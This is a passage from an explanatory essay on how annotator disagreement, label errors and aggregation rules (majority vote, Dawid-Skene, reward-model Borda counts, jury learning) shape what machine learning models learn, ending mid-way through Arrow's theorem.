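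A simpler possibility is that equal weights give more reliable estimates, as they often do in statistics. Autor and colleagues doubt this because neutral training would then have done better even without the adjustment, and it didn't. Their experiments cover only two kinds of image task and mostly one extreme ratio of costs. They cite Vanderschueren and colleagues, who concluded from an earlier comparison that including costs in the final decision matters more than whether they are introduced during training or afterward.

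### Keeping facts and values apart

If the result holds more widely, engineers have a practical reason to separate facts from values. They can use labels to train a model that estimates probabilities, then let people decide how much worse one mistake is than another. If a hospital decides that a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 99 times, it can change one number without retraining the model. Patients and regulators can also see that number and argue about it, which is much harder once training has mixed it into millions of weights. Rudner's critics recommended a similar division of labor for scientists.

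Under this arrangement, ordinary labeling teaches the model only part of what it needs to act well. Someone has to supply the costs, or a value learner like Dewey's has to infer them from other evidence, such as people's answers when it asks which of two mistakes is worse.

Neutral training also involves values, because it counts every picture equally. A model that can't learn everything then tends to learn most about what is common in its data. Adjusting the probabilities afterward can't add a distinction the model never learned. If it can't tell some people from gorillas, a high cost for that mistake can stop it from using the "gorilla" label, as Google did with its model, but can't teach it to tell them apart.

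Values can also enter through the labels. A radiologist who is 30% sure that an X-ray shows pneumonia may have to record "yes" or "no", and a careful one may record "yes" because a missed case is dangerous. A model trained on many such labels estimates how likely a radiologist is to record pneumonia, which could be well above the probability that the patient has it. If a hospital then applied the 99-to-1 ratio to that estimate, it would count the danger of a missed case twice.

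## When annotators disagree, is it error or a difference in values?

Two radiologists may record different answers for the same X-ray because one misread it, the picture is unclear, or one is more afraid of missing a case. Annotators can disagree about comments for equally varied reasons. Disagreement that comes mostly from carelessness contains almost no information about anyone's values, but disagreement that comes from people's convictions may be some of the best evidence of values in the dataset.

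### Measuring agreement

The percentage of items on which two annotators agree can be misleading when one label is rare. Suppose each annotator calls 20% of comments toxic, and they agree on 80% of all comments. If both had picked their 20% at random, they would both have said "toxic" for 4% of comments (0.2 × 0.2) and "not toxic" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would have agreed on 68% by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula, as given by Gala, in *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, is

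κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. The same 80% agreement gives very different values of kappa if toxic comments are more or less common.

| Share of comments each annotator calls toxic | Chance agreement | Kappa when they agree on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
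| 20% | 68% | 0.375 |
| 10% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the last row, the two annotators never call the same comment toxic. They agree on 80% of comments only because both consider most comments harmless.

A low kappa shows that annotators often disagree, but not why. Suppose two annotators share the same standards, by which 11% of comments are toxic, and each mislabels about 11% of comments at random. Their kappa is about 0.375. Two careful annotators with different standards can get the same result. Both object to insults, but one also objects to blasphemy and the other to sexual jokes. If insults, blasphemy and sexual jokes each make up a separate 10% of the comments, their kappa is also 0.375. Having everyone label the comments twice would distinguish the two cases, because the careless annotators would repeat their own answers only about 80% of the time.

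The average of many ratings can still be useful when agreement between individuals is low. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset for which 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were. Agreement was only 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle many annotators and rating scales. But each comment received 8.7 ratings on average, and the averaged ratings correlated at 0.67 with scores from an earlier project. Averaging cancels out some individual differences, whatever caused them.

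### Looking for wrong labels

The simplest source of disagreement is a slip, such as clicking the wrong button. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. The researchers used software to flag labels that a trained model's predictions made doubtful. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest datasets, and said whether they saw the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted the original label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

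They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw's sketches. But the workers' answers for four of the datasets show that some of these "errors" are disagreements.

| Dataset | Labels counted as errors | Most workers chose the other label | Most chose both or neither | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
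| MNIST (digits) | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 585 | 318 | 57 | 210 |
| ImageNet | 2,916 | 1,428 | 890 | 598 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 725 | 173 | – | 552 |

The ten MNIST digits with a clear alternative are probably mistakes, since the writer meant one numeral and the label gives another. For the film reviews, however, 76% of the errors are cases in which the five workers couldn't agree, and those reviews may be mixed rather than mislabeled.

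The estimate also leaves out any errors that the software didn't flag, because nobody checked those labels. This is probably one reason Northcutt and colleagues found errors in about 6% of ImageNet's validation pictures, while the later relabeling of every picture found about 12%.

### Pictures that people see differently

Sometimes careful people disagree because an item doesn't contain enough information. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, studied this with CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels. They chose it partly because people rarely disagree about sharp pictures.

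In total, 2,571 people made 511,400 judgments about the 10,000 test pictures, or about 51 per picture. They chose among ten labels, such as "cat", "deer" and "truck". The researchers shuffled the labels' positions on the screen, so a habit of clicking the first one couldn't consistently favor a particular label. They also regularly inserted obvious pictures and discarded the answers of 14 people who got more than a quarter of these wrong. The resulting dataset is called CIFAR-10H.

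Disagreement is concentrated in a minority of the pictures. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) calculated an uncertainty score for each picture from the CIFAR-10H answers, and over 80% scored below 0.1, meaning that the original label fit people's answers well. Random clicking would have spread the disagreement much more evenly. Differences in values explain it no better, because people's moral convictions don't affect whether a blurry cat looks like a deer to them.

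The disagreement is still useful. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of classifier on the full spread of people's answers, and again on single labels. Training on the spread raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on pictures that differed more from the training data. If 30% of people see a deer in a picture of a cat, a classifier can learn from their answers what the two animals have in common.

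### Sentences that people read differently

A sharper picture would settle many of the disputes in CIFAR-10H, but disputes about language can be harder to settle. In natural language inference, annotators read two sentences and judge whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an example in which 100 annotators judged whether advances in electronics come in waves, given that technological advances generally do. Of these, 82 thought that it followed, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. The answer depends on how closely "electronics" and "technological advances" are related.

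Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such disagreements disappear with more annotators. They collected about 50 ratings for each of 500 sentence pairs, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable ratings and adjusting for differences in how people used the slider, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

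If people are aiming at the same answer and missing it at random, their ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer, with a wider curve for harder questions. If people read the sentences in two different ways, the ratings should have two peaks. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both patterns to some of the ratings for each sentence pair and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had set aside. Most pairs had a single peak, but about 20% had a substantial second one. For example, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

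In a second experiment, annotators disagreed more when they had more context, even though context leaves fewer missing details that they might fill in differently. People compared either two words, two sentences, or a full paragraph and a sentence, and the variance of their ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this experiment exploratory, because longer texts are also more tiring to read. But the ratings also formed two peaks more clearly for sentences and paragraphs than for words, and tiredness should widen a single peak rather than create a second one.

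Two peaks in the annotators' answers are good evidence against random carelessness, but they don't always mean that both answers are defensible. If a third of annotators misunderstand the task in the same way, they will also produce a second peak, and adding more annotators won't remove it.

### Unclear instructions

Researchers can find out how much disagreement comes from the instructions by keeping the items the same and changing only what they tell annotators. Röttger and colleagues did this in a hate speech experiment. Most of the disagreement disappeared when annotators got detailed guidelines instead of a short definition, so it must have come from what the short definition left open.

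That doesn't make the disagreement a mistake, because annotators with the short definition had apparently relied on their own views. Detailed guidelines hide such differences without removing them. Gala's lecture quotes Aroyo and Welty's 2015 argument that more precise guidelines raise agreement without improving quality, because they force annotators to make choices they may not think are valid.

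### Asking annotators to review their reasons

The most direct way to separate slips from real differences of opinion is to ask annotators whether they stand by their answers. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI* with four annotators and 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The four gave each pair one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason made sense, including their own, without being told who had written it.

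The annotators approved 88.6% of their own reasons. The researchers counted a label as an error only if none of the people who had given it approved their own reason for it. By this standard, 129 of the 878 different labels (about 15%) were errors. For example, one annotator justified a label for a pair of sentences about Jesuits in Asia by saying that the speaker didn't understand, which had nothing to do with either sentence. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected this reason.

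| Labels included | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Average number of different labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Labels whose authors approved their own reasons | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Labels whose reasons most of the other annotators approved | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Part of the increase in agreement is automatic, since deleting unpopular labels leaves fewer to disagree about. But the last column shows that 1.5 labels per pair remained even after annotators had withdrawn their own mistakes, which means much of the disagreement was between people who still stood by their answers.

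Self-review is also an imperfect way to identify errors, because annotators can approve the same mistake twice. They also saw everyone else's reasons before judging their own, so some may have changed their minds because of a good argument or because they were outnumbered. In one case, the first sentence said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected that reason, although two of the others found it sensible. The researchers recorded an error, but the annotator may have abandoned a defensible reading.

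*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also uses repeated judgments, applying a statistical model to the same data to estimate each item's difficulty separately from annotators' habitual differences. This works much less well with only one judgment per person.

### Do toxicity ratings follow people's attitudes?

None of these studies tests whether values cause disagreement, because moral convictions have little bearing on judgments about blurry animals or newspaper prices. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts, then measured their convictions with questionnaires about racism, free speech, tradition and other subjects. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five used African American English, and five contained swearwords but no prejudice.

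For the anti-Black posts, annotators' attitudes predicted their offensiveness ratings much better than race or gender did. The table shows how each characteristic was related to those ratings. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows roughly what share of the variation in annotators' average ratings each characteristic explains.

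| Characteristic of the annotator | Effect size | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Scores higher on a scale of racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Believes more strongly that hate speech is harmful | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Believes more strongly that offensive speech should be free | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Is conservative rather than liberal | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Is a woman rather than a man | d = 0.32 | 2–3% |
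| Is Black rather than White | d = 0.30 | 1% |

These shares overlap, so they can't be added. When people rated how racist the posts were, the correlation with racist beliefs was stronger, at −0.57, but Black and White annotators did not differ significantly.

This is strong evidence that some labels carry information about values, but the size of the effect depends on the posts. The scale of racist beliefs partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts plays down anti-Black racism. Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist, so a large correlation is almost guaranteed.

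The effects were weaker for other posts. More traditional annotators found swearing more offensive (r = 0.25). Annotators with more racist beliefs were only very slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist (r = 0.09), and Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found those posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but Sap and colleagues reported no significant association between ratings of those posts and annotators' race, gender or politics.

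### Safety ratings for chatbots

Developers of chatbots also rely on people's judgments of what is unsafe. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation.

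*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these conversations. A person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says that it will be there when they return. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence made Black raters more sensitive to the subject, which is plausible. But they chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how large such differences usually are.

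Across all 1,340 conversations in the dataset, Homan and colleagues found that combinations of raters' characteristics mattered. For instance, race and gender together had strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Some groups were very small, including one of only ten Indigenous raters, so the findings about them need confirmation.

Aroyo and colleagues also compared the crowd with trust and safety experts. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of the 350 conversations, and in most of these the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The disagreement could reflect different values, but the experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may just know the company's rules better.

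### How much does group membership explain?

Real group differences can still explain very little of the disagreement between annotators. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that, in ten datasets of subjective judgments, information about the annotators accounted for between 1.4% and 10.6% of the total variation in the labels. In the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters, similar information accounted for more than 70% of the variation in responses.

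The total includes differences between the texts, some of which are worse than others, so these figures understate how much the information explains about disagreements over the same text. The calculation also ignored combinations of characteristics. But another test had a similar result. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) built models that predict how each annotator will label toxic comments, and found that adding demographic information did not significantly improve them. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Women may on average rate a comment as slightly more toxic than men do, but this doesn't reliably predict how any particular woman will rate it.

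Some reported group differences may be partly due to how the data were analyzed. The original analysis of POPQUORN found significant differences by race and age, with annotators aged 60 to 64 rating comments about 0.3 points higher than the youngest group on a five-point scale. But each person rated about 50 comments, and the analysis did not account for the similarity among one person's ratings. If a few strict annotators happen to be in their sixties, their hundreds of ratings can look like strong evidence of an age effect.

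Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed POPQUORN, controlling for each annotator's general strictness. No annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own, either there or in a second dataset on hate speech. The remaining effects came mostly from features of the comments, and some came from combinations of annotator and comment. For instance, older annotators reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger ones. The method shrinks small and uncertain effects toward zero, so these results don't rule out differences between groups. They suggest that differences appear with particular kinds of comment, as in Sap and colleagues' study.

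If race, age and gender explain little of the disagreement, the rest isn't necessarily noise. Two women of the same age and race can have opposite views on free speech. The unexplained part includes those individual convictions as well as slips, tiredness and different readings of the instructions.

### From noise to signal

For decades, most annotation projects treated disagreement as label noise and tried to minimize it. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued that this approach assumes a single ground truth that often doesn't exist. People may disagree because a question is subjective or because several answers are plausible. Plank proposed the name "human label variation" and wanted researchers to account for it when they collect data, train models and test them. One practical reason to do so is that CIFAR-10 classifiers improved when they were trained on the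 spread of human labels for each image.

Xu and colleagues go further, arguing that developers should preserve human label variation as an end in itself, even when it doesn't improve a model's performance. They are mainly concerned with the preference comparisons used to train chatbots, because major public datasets either have only one annotator per comparison or combine several annotators' judgments into a single verdict. They cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets. Fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were due to error alone.

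Even if the other three-quarters are legitimate, they don't all involve moral values. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, two annotators disagree about whether a list of blue cocktails should begin with the recipes or a friendly introduction. A chatbot might reasonably adapt to each person's taste here, but their disagreement doesn't show how they think people should treat each other.

The opposite worry is that researchers will treat careless answers as perspectives. Homayounirad and colleagues, for example, used labels from four annotators and counted an argument as subjective if even one of them gave it a different set of values from the others. If each annotator made a random slip on 5% of yes-or-no questions, at least one would differ from the others on about 19% of the questions, even if all four held the same opinions.

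Careless raters are common enough to matter. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 people, 15% of their raters, including some who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. If these people had stayed, their answers would have looked like differences of opinion. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design needs more work, and Xu and colleagues agree that it remains difficult.

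But strict filtering can remove sincere people. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters, and one of their warning signs was an unusually high rate of disagreement with others. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 workers whose ratings didn't match other people's well enough. Someone with rare but firm convictions could fail either test. Homan and colleagues reduced this risk by inspecting the flagged raters' answers before excluding anyone, but whoever inspects the answers still has to judge whether an unusual one is sincere.

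Checks for annotator error are safer when they don't depend on agreement with the majority about disputed items. Test questions with obvious answers can catch people who aren't paying attention, and written reasons can expose a misreading. Asking the same question again later can show whether an answer is stable, which it may not be if the annotator never had an opinion. Each check can still miss errors. For example, a person may misunderstand a question the same way twice. Projects also have to include these checks from the start, and most collect only three to five ratings per item, according to Aroyo and colleagues.

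## What happens when disagreeing labels are combined into one?

Many projects collect several labels for each item but train the classifier on a single combined label. They have to choose a rule for combining the labels, usually a majority vote. How well the vote works depends on whether the annotators were trying to establish a fact.

### Votes about facts and votes about taste

Suppose three annotators decide whether a handwritten digit is a 1 or a 7. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With 11 such annotators, it is right 98.8% of the time.

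This is an example of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently, adding voters moves the majority's accuracy toward 100%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35.2% of the time, and adding more voters lowers the accuracy further.

The theorem doesn't apply if there is no right answer. Suppose 60% of a community sincerely considers friendly swearing toxic and 40% sincerely doesn't. A majority of three randomly chosen members will call it toxic 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. The larger panel reflects the community's majority view more reliably, but the minority votes it overrides aren't mistakes.

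Small panels also produce inconsistent labels. If a different three-person panel labels each comment, two identical comments from this example will get different labels about 46% of the time. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes the same problem with hate speech. One panel finds a phrase offensive and another doesn't, so the majority labels contradict each other even if every annotator is consistent.

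Testing a classifier against majority labels can hide how many people disagree with it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier result in which the score for toxicity classifiers fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the test also counted the labels of people outside the majority. On this measure, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

### Giving accurate annotators more weight

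A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered an alternative for patient records, in which observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together:

1. Estimate the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
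2. Treat those estimates as correct, and calculate how often each annotator gives each wrong answer.
3. Estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to annotators who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 uses this formula, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends for combining labels from several AI models:

P(true label is k) ∝ π(k) × Π θₘ(zₘ | k)

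Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and π(k) is the share of items whose true label is k. The label annotator m gave is zₘ, and θₘ(zₘ | k) is the probability that this annotator gives that label when the true label is k. The symbol Π means the product of these probabilities over all annotators.

Annotators' accuracy can be estimated without an answer key, from how often they agree with one another. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common. The accurate annotator agrees with each of the others on 59% of items, while the other two agree with each other on only 52%. Given enough items, the algorithm can use this difference to identify the accurate annotator. If that person then says "attack" and the other two say "no attack", the formula gives "attack" a probability of 89%, even though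 the majority chose "no attack".

On a question of taste, the same reasoning makes a consistent minority look inaccurate. Imagine five annotators who label 100 comments:

| Type of comment | Number | Annotators 1, 2 and 3 | Annotators 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 40 | Toxic | Toxic |
| Friendly swearing | 20 | Toxic | Not toxic |
| Polite | 40 | Not toxic | Not toxic |

In step 1, the majority vote labels 60 comments toxic. In step 2, annotators 1, 2 and 3 therefore have no errors, while annotators 4 and 5 have missed 20 of the 60 toxic comments. In step 3, the three apparently perfect annotators call the swearing toxic, so its probability of being toxic is 100%. The algorithm stops there because nothing changes after that. It has turned a 60–40 split into certainty and given two people an error rate of one-third on toxic comments, even though they applied their own standard without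 error.

The labels also fit the opposite conclusion, that the swearing is harmless and the first three annotators are wrong. But the algorithm assumes that people make mistakes independently, and three people are less likely than two to make the same 20 mistakes by chance. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels" because it infers reliability from agreement with other annotators.

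An algorithm that rates annotators' accuracy could penalize people with relevant experience. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own lives and labeled the tweets differently than graduate students did. If the students had been in the majority, the algorithm could have rated the community members as less accurate.

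A later model called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is. It can therefore attribute some disagreement to a hard item rather than an unreliable annotator, but it still assumes that every item has one true label.

Researchers also use the Dawid-Skene algorithm for subjective labels. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) introduces a quicker version for sentiment classification, and *DAiSEE* (2016) uses the original to combine judgments of how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated people looked in 9,068 video snippets. Whether someone is bored may be a matter of fact, but if all the annotators mistake a thoughtful face for a bored one, the algorithm will count their agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

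### How preference learning counts votes

Reward models, which learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, also combine people's judgments, but without an explicit vote. Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and leave out who made each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information "hidden context" and work out how it affects the results of standard training.

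In the simplest case, annotators compare only two answers, A and B, and fall into two groups that value them differently:

| Group | Share of annotators | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller group | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 4 |

Everyone reports their preference honestly, so 60% of the comparisons favor A. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for training reward models, then gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. But B's average benefit is 4, because the 40% who prefer it value it at 10, while A's average benefit is 0.6. The comparisons would be the same if the smaller group valued B at 1,000, because people report only which answer they prefer, not by how much.

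Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. Most users benefit slightly, while some low-income students miss information they need to afford college.

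Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a score named after a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that annotators prefer it to the other answers, so with more than two answers, the ranking doesn't simply follow the majority. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and pairs that developers choose uniformly at random, so real reward models will follow the rule only approximately.

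Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.2 | 0 |

B now gets the highest reward, though 60% of annotators like A best. A would win if C weren't an option, even though everyone agrees that C is worse than B. Developers could therefore change which answer wins by changing which other answers they ask about.

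Annotators could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If those who favor A pretended to like C better than B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and A would win. A would win even if only slightly more than a third of them lied. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can reward this kind of misreporting. To exploit it, an annotator would need some idea of how other people answer. Paid crowd workers rarely have that, but an organized group might.

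If annotators' differences are random and follow the same pattern for every answer, the rewards learned from their preferences usually still rank answers by average benefit. The ranking can go wrong when some people have much more at stake in certain answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are.

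Ratings contain some of the missing information. If people reported the values in the first example truthfully, a model that learned to predict the average rating would favor B. But someone who wants B could exaggerate, and one person's 10 may not mean the same as another's. Even if the ratings are honest, someone has to decide how much influence intense preferences should have. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

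### Keeping the disagreement

One alternative is to train on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who gave each answer. Peterson and colleagues improved their image classifiers by training them this way. But reliable soft labels require many annotators per item, and as Gordon and colleagues note, they show how many people disagree but not who disagrees or why. A moderation program that removes every comment that more than half of annotators would call toxic is still applying a majority vote, even if it was trained on soft labels.

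Siththaranjan and colleagues tried something similar with reward models. They used a public dataset in which some comparisons record which chatbot response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They trained models that give each response a range of possible scores, then used a score near the bottom of that range. This penalizes responses that look good by one standard and bad by the other. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into responding harmfully.

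| Comparisons used in training | Method | Model preferred the harmful response | Matched annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | One score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | One score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the low end of the range of scores, not from the range alone. The developers chose to be cautious when standards conflict. The disagreement in this case came from two sets of instructions, and disagreements between people may be harder to detect.

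Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept each annotator's labels separate. Their main model has shared layers that process the text and a small output layer for each annotator. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people had labeled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The model predicts how all 18 would label each post and then takes a majority vote of those predictions.

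This model matched the original majority labels better than a model trained on them did, with an F1 score of 59.5 out of 100 instead of 57.3. This might be because it learns from each person's labels, which are consistent until a vote combines them. Training took 22.3 minutes instead of 20.5. Training 18 completely separate models took 158.4 minutes, and their F1 score was only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labeled few posts.

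The results for emotion labels were less clear. With all 82 annotators, the new model scored higher for two emotions and lower for four. With only the 53 annotators who each gave more than 1,000 labels, it scored higher for four and lower for two. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

The predicted disagreement may be more useful than the gain in accuracy. On the Gab posts, it tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. It was also much higher when the model got the majority label wrong, so a platform could send the posts with the most predicted disagreement to human moderators.

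The method requires datasets that record who gave each label, and many don't. Some projects also have thousands of annotators, and a separate output for each one takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and gives each group one output. This outperformed both majority labels and separate models for each annotator, and it took less computation than the separate models. A model that predicts how a particular person reacts to hate speech may also reveal views that the person never agreed to publish.

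### Choosing whose views count

If a model predicts each annotator's labels separately, a developer can choose which annotators' predicted labels count. In Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning", the developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men with equal numbers from four racial groups. The program randomly picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages their ratings. It does this for 100 juries and uses the median result.

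On a toxicity dataset whose ratings run from 0 to 4, a standard model's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average, and the jury model's by 0.61. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version of the jury model given only annotators' demographic groups had an average error of 0.81 across all annotators, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. This fits the finding that demographic groups explain little of annotators' disagreement.

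Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. The researchers could analyze 16 of the juries, which on average had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White people. Using these juries instead of a standard classifier changed 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic, mostly for divisive comments.

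The experiment shows that the choice of jury matters, but it can't show that the new decisions were better. A developer could fill a jury with racists, and the program would accurately predict their verdicts. Gordon and colleagues also worry that platforms might blame an unpopular decision on the jury, although the platform chose its members. They recommend publishing each jury's makeup and letting people object to it. The jurors never see the comments and can't correct a wrong prediction of their views.

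Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group labels by the values behind them instead of assigning each annotator a fixed set of values. For example, someone might support euthanizing an injured animal because of its right not to suffer, or oppose it because of its right to life. They group labels by similar reasons, by a standard list of ten values, or by annotators' demographics. They propose demographic groups for tasks where social and cultural background influences judgments and fairness to every group is critical.

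Parappan and Henao designed their model to be calibrated within each group. If it gives many comments a 70% chance of being unsafe according to one group, then about 70% of that group's labels for those comments should be "unsafe". To test this, they compare predicted probabilities with actual frequencies and fit a line to the results. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the model is overconfident. The table shows results for the chatbot safety ratings that Aroyo and colleagues collected, with demographic groups standing in for values. Ranking accuracy is measured as before, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

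| Method | Ranking accuracy | Average slope within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| One output per annotator | 0.70 | 1.11 |
| Earlier model that uses group descriptions | 0.73 | 1.07 |
| Parappan and Henao's model | 0.76 | 1.02 |

The last two models have an advantage in this test because they are given the groups each labeler belongs to. The fairest comparison is therefore between those two, and the new model's improvement is modest. The advantage could be even greater when researchers group labels by people's reasons, because someone who mentions an animal's right not to suffer has already strongly hinted at their answer.

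Parappan and Henao also measured how much disagreement remains within groups of raters. In the safety ratings, grouping people by gender removed 2% of the disagreement, while grouping them by gender, ethnicity, age, location and education together removed 51%. But those five characteristics allow 120 combinations, and each conversation had only about 60 raters. Many groups must contain only one person, and a group of one has no disagreement, so 51% probably overstates how much the characteristics explain.

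Someone has to specify which values such a model should apply. A person asking for advice can state their own values or choose them from a list. A new comment on a public forum doesn't come with a set of values, so the platform has to decide whose to use.

### Combining labels as social choice

Social choice theory is the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that training a reward model on many people's comparisons applies such a rule, whether or not the developers know it. A majority vote favors the largest group, averaging ratings favors people with intense preferences, and a jury favors the people the developer selects for it.

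More data can't determine which rule for combining labels is right. In the example with two answers, researchers who knew everyone's preferences perfectly could still disagree about whether it is fairer to give a small benefit to 60% of people or a large one to 40%. Even if every label is good evidence of its annotator's values, a model trained on the combined labels also reflects someone else's judgment about how to combine them.

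Mathematics limits what any rule can achieve. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. Arrow wanted a rule that works for every set of rankings and meets three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
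- No single person always gets their way.

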